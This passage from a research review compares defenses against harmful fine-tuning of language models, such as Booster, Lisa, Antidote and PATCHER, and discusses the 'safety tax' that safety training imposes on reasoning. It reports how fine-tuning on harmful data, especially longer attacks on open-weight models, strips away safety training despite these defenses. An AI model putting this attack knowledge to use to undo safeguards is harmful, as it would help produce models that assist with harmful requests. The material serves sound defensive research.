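A provider can use both Booster and Lisa, since they work at different stages. On GSM8K, the combination had an average harmful score of 1.9 across harmful ratios from 5 to 20 percent, compared with 11.5 for Booster alone and 10.4 for Lisa alone. The score stayed at 2.0 with 2,000 examples. Accuracy averaged 13.8 percent, above Lisa's 12.0 but well below Booster's 18.1, and the provider again has to do extra work on every job.

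Combining Booster with Vaccine helped less. In a test with only 500 safe answers for the safety training, it lowered the average score from 45.1 to 41.2. Booster also depends on ample safety data. Its score on the standard job was 8.3 with 5,000 safe answers but 26.6 with 500.

### Why the scores do not match the Lisa paper

When 10 percent of the fine-tuning data is harmful, Lisa's harmful score is 23.7 in the Booster paper and 40.2 in the Lisa paper. The gap comes from different starting points, not from an improvement in Lisa. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the undefended model scored 1.3 in the Booster experiments and 34.6 in the Lisa experiments.

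The most likely reason is the safety training. For Lisa, the group used the answers that BeaverTails labels safe, while for Booster they used a version of BeaverTails that Rosati's team had enriched for research on this kind of attack. Booster's experiment also used a smaller customer dataset, with 1,000 examples instead of 5,000, and changed several training settings. Because the experiments differed, Booster's 8.3 cannot be compared with Lisa's 40.2.

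### One-time cost

Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours without it, and peak memory rose from 49 to 58 gigabytes. Fine-tuning a customer's model afterward took 0.10 hours, the same as with no defense. RepNoise, another defense, needed 2.69 hours and 72 gigabytes for safety training.

If Lisa lengthens a six-minute job by 8.3 percent, as it did on the group's hardware in the earlier paper, it adds about 30 seconds per customer. Booster's extra 1.32 hours would then equal Lisa's total extra time after roughly 160 customers. That is a small number for a large provider, but safety training for a commercial model is a much larger job than the one here, and Booster would roughly triple the time it takes.

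### Sensitivity to the settings

Booster works only within a range of settings. Outside that range, the model can end up less safe than with no defense. The scores below are for the standard job, with α fixed at 0.1.

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 27.0 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 77.2 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that with a very large λ the model can no longer learn the safe answers properly. The step length α matters just as much. With λ at 5, the score was 4.7 at α = 0.01 and 8.3 at 0.1, but 72.4 at 0.5, perhaps because such a long step no longer resembles real fine-tuning. A provider needs only a small number of harmful examples for the simulation, but 20 were too few. The score was 54.0 with 20 examples and 5.1 with 50.

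These figures also show the limits of the flattening explanation. If the penalty were simply λα‖∇h(w)‖, then λ = 1 with α = 0.1 would penalize the slope twice as strongly as λ = 5 with α = 0.01. Yet the first pair gave 26.0, about the same as no defense, and the second gave 4.7, so Booster's effect in practice must depend on more than the product of the two settings.

Chance differences between runs are not negligible, but they are too small to explain that gap. Setting either λ or α to zero turns Booster into SFT, so those two versions and SFT itself should have scored the same, but they scored 27.0, 31.8 and 33.7. Booster's default settings scored 8.3 in most tables and 4.0 in another. Booster's lead over Lisa on movie reviews is much larger than these variations, while the difference between their four-task averages is much smaller.

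The Booster paper names the choice of settings as the method's main limitation. It reports that the best values of λ and α vary with the customer's task, but the provider has to fix both before knowing what any customer will want.

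## Do the defenses hold up in later tests, and what does safety training cost?

Some of the earliest criticism of these defenses came from their own developers. Huang and Liu, working with three researchers at Dolby Laboratories but without Ilhan, tested Vaccine, Lisa, RepNoise and LDIFS, a method that limits changes in a model's embeddings. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the number of passes over the customer's data. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) reports that raising either one weakened all four defenses. Taking larger steps, or more of them, moves the model further from its safety-trained state. A provider cannot always avoid this, because some tasks need such training for good accuracy.

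### Repairing the finished model

Antidote repairs the model after fine-tuning, without changing either training stage. The provider runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and scores each parameter by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the inputs it acts on. A parameter of 0.2 acting on inputs of size 3 scores 0.6, while a parameter of 0.5 acting on inputs of size 0.1 scores 0.05. The provider then sets the highest-scoring 20 percent of parameters to zero, or 5 percent for a model fine-tuned on math problems. In principle, this works regardless of how the model was fine-tuned.

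Antidote repaired only part of the damage when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples, mostly movie reviews, at a high learning rate. Averaged over tests in which 0 to 50 percent of the examples were harmful, the harmful score was 60.9 with Antidote, 63.8 with Lisa, 73.5 with SFT and 73.7 with Vaccine. Accuracy was about two points lower with Antidote than with SFT. The parameters that matter most for harmful text probably matter for ordinary text too, which limits how many the provider can remove.

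### Longer attacks on open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it for as long as they like. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether defenses survive this. They classified fifteen defenses by how each is meant to stop an attacker. Twelve, including Vaccine and Booster, are meant to keep the model from learning harmful answers. The other three let it learn them but are meant to make its general abilities collapse in the process. According to the researchers' analysis, all fifteen prepare the model for a limited attack, such as a small shift in its embeddings or a single simulated training step, and nothing maintains the protection once training changes the model more than that.

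The researchers then applied six of the defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, to four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They then gave each trained model 1,000 other harmful prompts, and a judge model rated from 0 to 1 how useful each answer was for the harmful request.

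Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is a better way to judge how badly the defenses failed than counting runs. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, as it did in the undefended model, so the defenses did not delay the rise much.

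Harmfulness rose in all 12 of Booster's runs, and on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, it ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's. With Vaccine on Llama-2 at that learning rate, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and also raised accuracy on general multiple-choice questions from 45.1 to 53.7 percent.

VAA, a defense that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily, was the exception. On Zephyr, its harmfulness never passed 0.069. But before the attack, the defended model answered only 42.5 percent of the general questions correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for ordinary Zephyr, so VAA may have achieved part of its safety by making the model less capable. CTRAP, a defense Huang co-wrote, is meant to make an attacked model collapse, but at the highest learning rate Zephyr's accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 percent, while its harmfulness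 rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

Each run used a single random seed, and every attack used the same dataset, so small differences between defenses are weak evidence that one is better than another. The researchers also compared several configurations of four defenses and picked the best, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the last training checkpoint. Booster depends heavily on its settings, so a different configuration might have lasted longer. Tuning or chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, which appeared on all four models.

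### When the provider controls training

Ilhan and his co-authors designed Booster for a service where the provider controls training. In their standard test, with 10 percent harmful data, they trained the model on 100 harmful examples 20 times each, or 2,000 in total. In Zloczower and colleagues' attack, the total was 27,000, with no ordinary examples mixed in. The result is strong evidence against relying on Booster to protect a model whose parameters anyone can download, but weaker evidence about a hosted service, where the provider can cap the learning rate and the length of the job.

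That cap helps only if the customer's task can be learned within it, and Booster gave much weaker protection in the group's own larger jobs. Providers can't set such a cap on services where customers write their own training loop.

### Lisa and Booster in other teams' tests

Several teams have since tested Lisa and Booster under service conditions, as baselines for new defenses. Of these tests, *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful check on the original results because its setup is close to the Booster paper's. The team used Llama-2-7B, 1,000 examples for most tasks and 20 passes over the data, and averaged most results over three seeds.

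The table compares harmful scores from that test with two others. The last column is the score for the defense each team was proposing.

| Test | Model | Harmful ratio | SFT | Lisa | Booster | New defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, average of four tasks | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 33.6 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, average of four tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 70.7 | 52.5 | 62.3 | 5.7 |
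| Liu and colleagues, math problems | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 10% | 27.6 | 14.8 | not tested | 8.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, math problems | Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 10% | 27.3 | 32.2 | not tested | 8.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues largely reproduced the original findings. On movie reviews, Booster cut the harmful score by 61 percent relative to SFT, compared with 59 percent in the Booster paper at the same harmful ratio. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, Booster again barely lowered the harmful score, to 36.9 from 39.5 for SFT, while Lisa lowered it to 11.4. On math problems, Booster was safer than Lisa when up to 10 percent of the data was harmful, but less safe from 15 percent upward. Booster's model solved more of the problems, 16.2 percent on average compared with 9.4 percent for Lisa's. Booster's harmful score rose steeply when Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of passes from 10 to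 100 or raised the learning rate.

Their own defense, Antibody, works during both safety training and fine-tuning. The safety training resembles Booster's. During fine-tuning, the provider gives less weight to an example when the model is more likely to refuse than to give the customer's answer. On math problems mixed with 20 percent harmful data, the safety training alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0, and adding the weighting lowered it to 4.4. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that a complete solution will need defenses at both stages.

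Booster did far worse in Lu and colleagues' test, which used its recommended settings on a newer model. On math problems, it was no better than SFT (71.5 against 71.1). Poor tuning may explain some of the gap, since Booster is sensitive to its settings, as Li and colleagues also warn. Lu and colleagues explain it differently. They restricted training to a small, randomly chosen set of directions in which the parameters could move, and the model still recovered harmful behavior in every trial. They conclude that there are too many routes back to harmful behavior for a defense to block one by one.

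Lisa's record is better, though uneven. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Huang also co-wrote, tested Lisa while training all of each model's parameters for five passes over 1,000 examples. Lisa nearly halved the harmful score of Llama3-8B-Instruct and raised its math accuracy from 64.7 to 69.5 percent, but Gemma2-9B-Instruct was less safe with Lisa than with no defense. Lisa also increased training time from 0.19 to 0.42 hours, a far larger increase than in the Lisa paper.

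Each team's own method again performed best in its comparison. The rankings of the older defenses are more trustworthy, since no team had an obvious reason to favor either Lisa or Booster.

### Simulating a longer attack

If Booster fails because it prepares for a single training step, simulating more steps should help. A team from Tsinghua University and other institutions tried this in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Their method, PATCHER, trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records how much each parameter changes. It then trains the original model to give safe answers even with those changes added to its parameters. To save computing time, it reuses each set of changes for 1,000 training steps.

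The team tested PATCHER on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. The attack changed every parameter, whereas the Booster experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. On BeaverTails prompts, 43.4 percent of answers were harmful with Booster, 38.8 percent with SFT and 18.1 percent with PATCHER, averaged over five seeds. Booster was no better than SFT on two other sets of prompts either. PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated only 50 steps and improved quickly as that rose to 300, which is direct evidence that the length of the simulated attack matters.

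Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, where they prove a limit on how far harmful loss can fall during an attack. The limit depends partly on the slope of the loss at every point along the way, so if a defense flattens only the starting point, as Booster does, later steps can still reduce the harmful loss. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface and training on the whole dataset at every step. Real language models meet neither condition, so the result suggests what might work but doesn't guarantee it.

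BECON combines a penalty much like Booster's with a second one that makes the harmful loss curve sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. This uneven curvature slows training. On math problems with 20 percent harmful data, the harmful score was 23.9 for SFT, 20.1 with the curvature penalty alone, 10.4 with the Booster-like penalty alone and 3.7 with both.

The same researchers also attacked BECON as someone with the downloaded model would, using only harmful data. Its harmful score was 1.0 after five passes over the data, 27.5 after 20 and 52.5 after 100. RepNoise and TAR both ended at about 55. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

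### The safety tax

A provider whose model has become less safe could repeat the safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks this can have for large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Ilhan is the third of the paper's seven authors.

Other teams had trained all three models to reason, starting from Qwen-32B-instruct but using different data. The base model's harmful score was 16.7, and reasoning training raised it to between 29.5 and 60.4. This is a much larger loss of safety than the group had found after fine-tuning on clean movie reviews.

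Huang and colleagues then trained each model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. In SafeChain, made by another team, the model reasons at length about the request before refusing. Huang's team measured reasoning ability mainly on GPQA, which consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

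| Model | Harmful score before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | GPQA accuracy before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |

DirectRefusal made all three models refuse almost every harmful request, but it erased their gains from reasoning training. On s1.1-32B, average accuracy over GPQA and two sets of math problems fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the base model's 40.8. SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3, but it did not make the model as safe as DirectRefusal did. The group calls this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

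Models did not always become safer in exchange for the ability they lost, though the word "tax" suggests they would. On LIMO-32B, training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by eight points and did not improve the harmful score. On the DeepSeek model, it lowered accuracy by one point and the harmful score by 8.6. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less accuracy because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, so they resembled the answers it would have written itself.

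The experiment does not establish that learning to refuse damages reasoning. DirectRefusal also teaches a model to think for only one short sentence, and a model that carried this habit over to science questions would do badly on them. The paper does not test training on equally short but harmless examples, which would have separated the two effects. The group also did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. The harmful score covers some very mild requests, such as one for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word.

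### Can a developer avoid the trade-off?

The group's result contradicts an earlier finding by SafeChain's developers that training on their data could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues caution that they used only supervised fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning might behave differently. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning in the final stage of training R1, with the stated aim of improving both safety and reasoning.

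*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers several remedies, including merging models and reinforcement learning that accounts for the difficulty of examples. It concludes that they reduce the loss but leave a slight drawback. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes others, such as keeping the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter chains of thought gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. That result is hard to reconcile with the heavy losses from DirectRefusal, unless DirectRefusal's single fixed sentence caused them or shortening the chains stops helping below some length.

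*SAVeR²* (November 2026) counts any fall in a reasoning score after safety training as a safety tax. Its method is meant to avoid such a fall with reinforcement learning. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that pass automatic checks.

A model can combine strong reasoning with strong safety. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei compared 32 models and found that the three safest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, were all reasoning models. They attribute this safety to the models' ability to reason about a request and reflect on their own answers. They compared only finished models, so the study doesn't show how much better these three might have reasoned without safety training.
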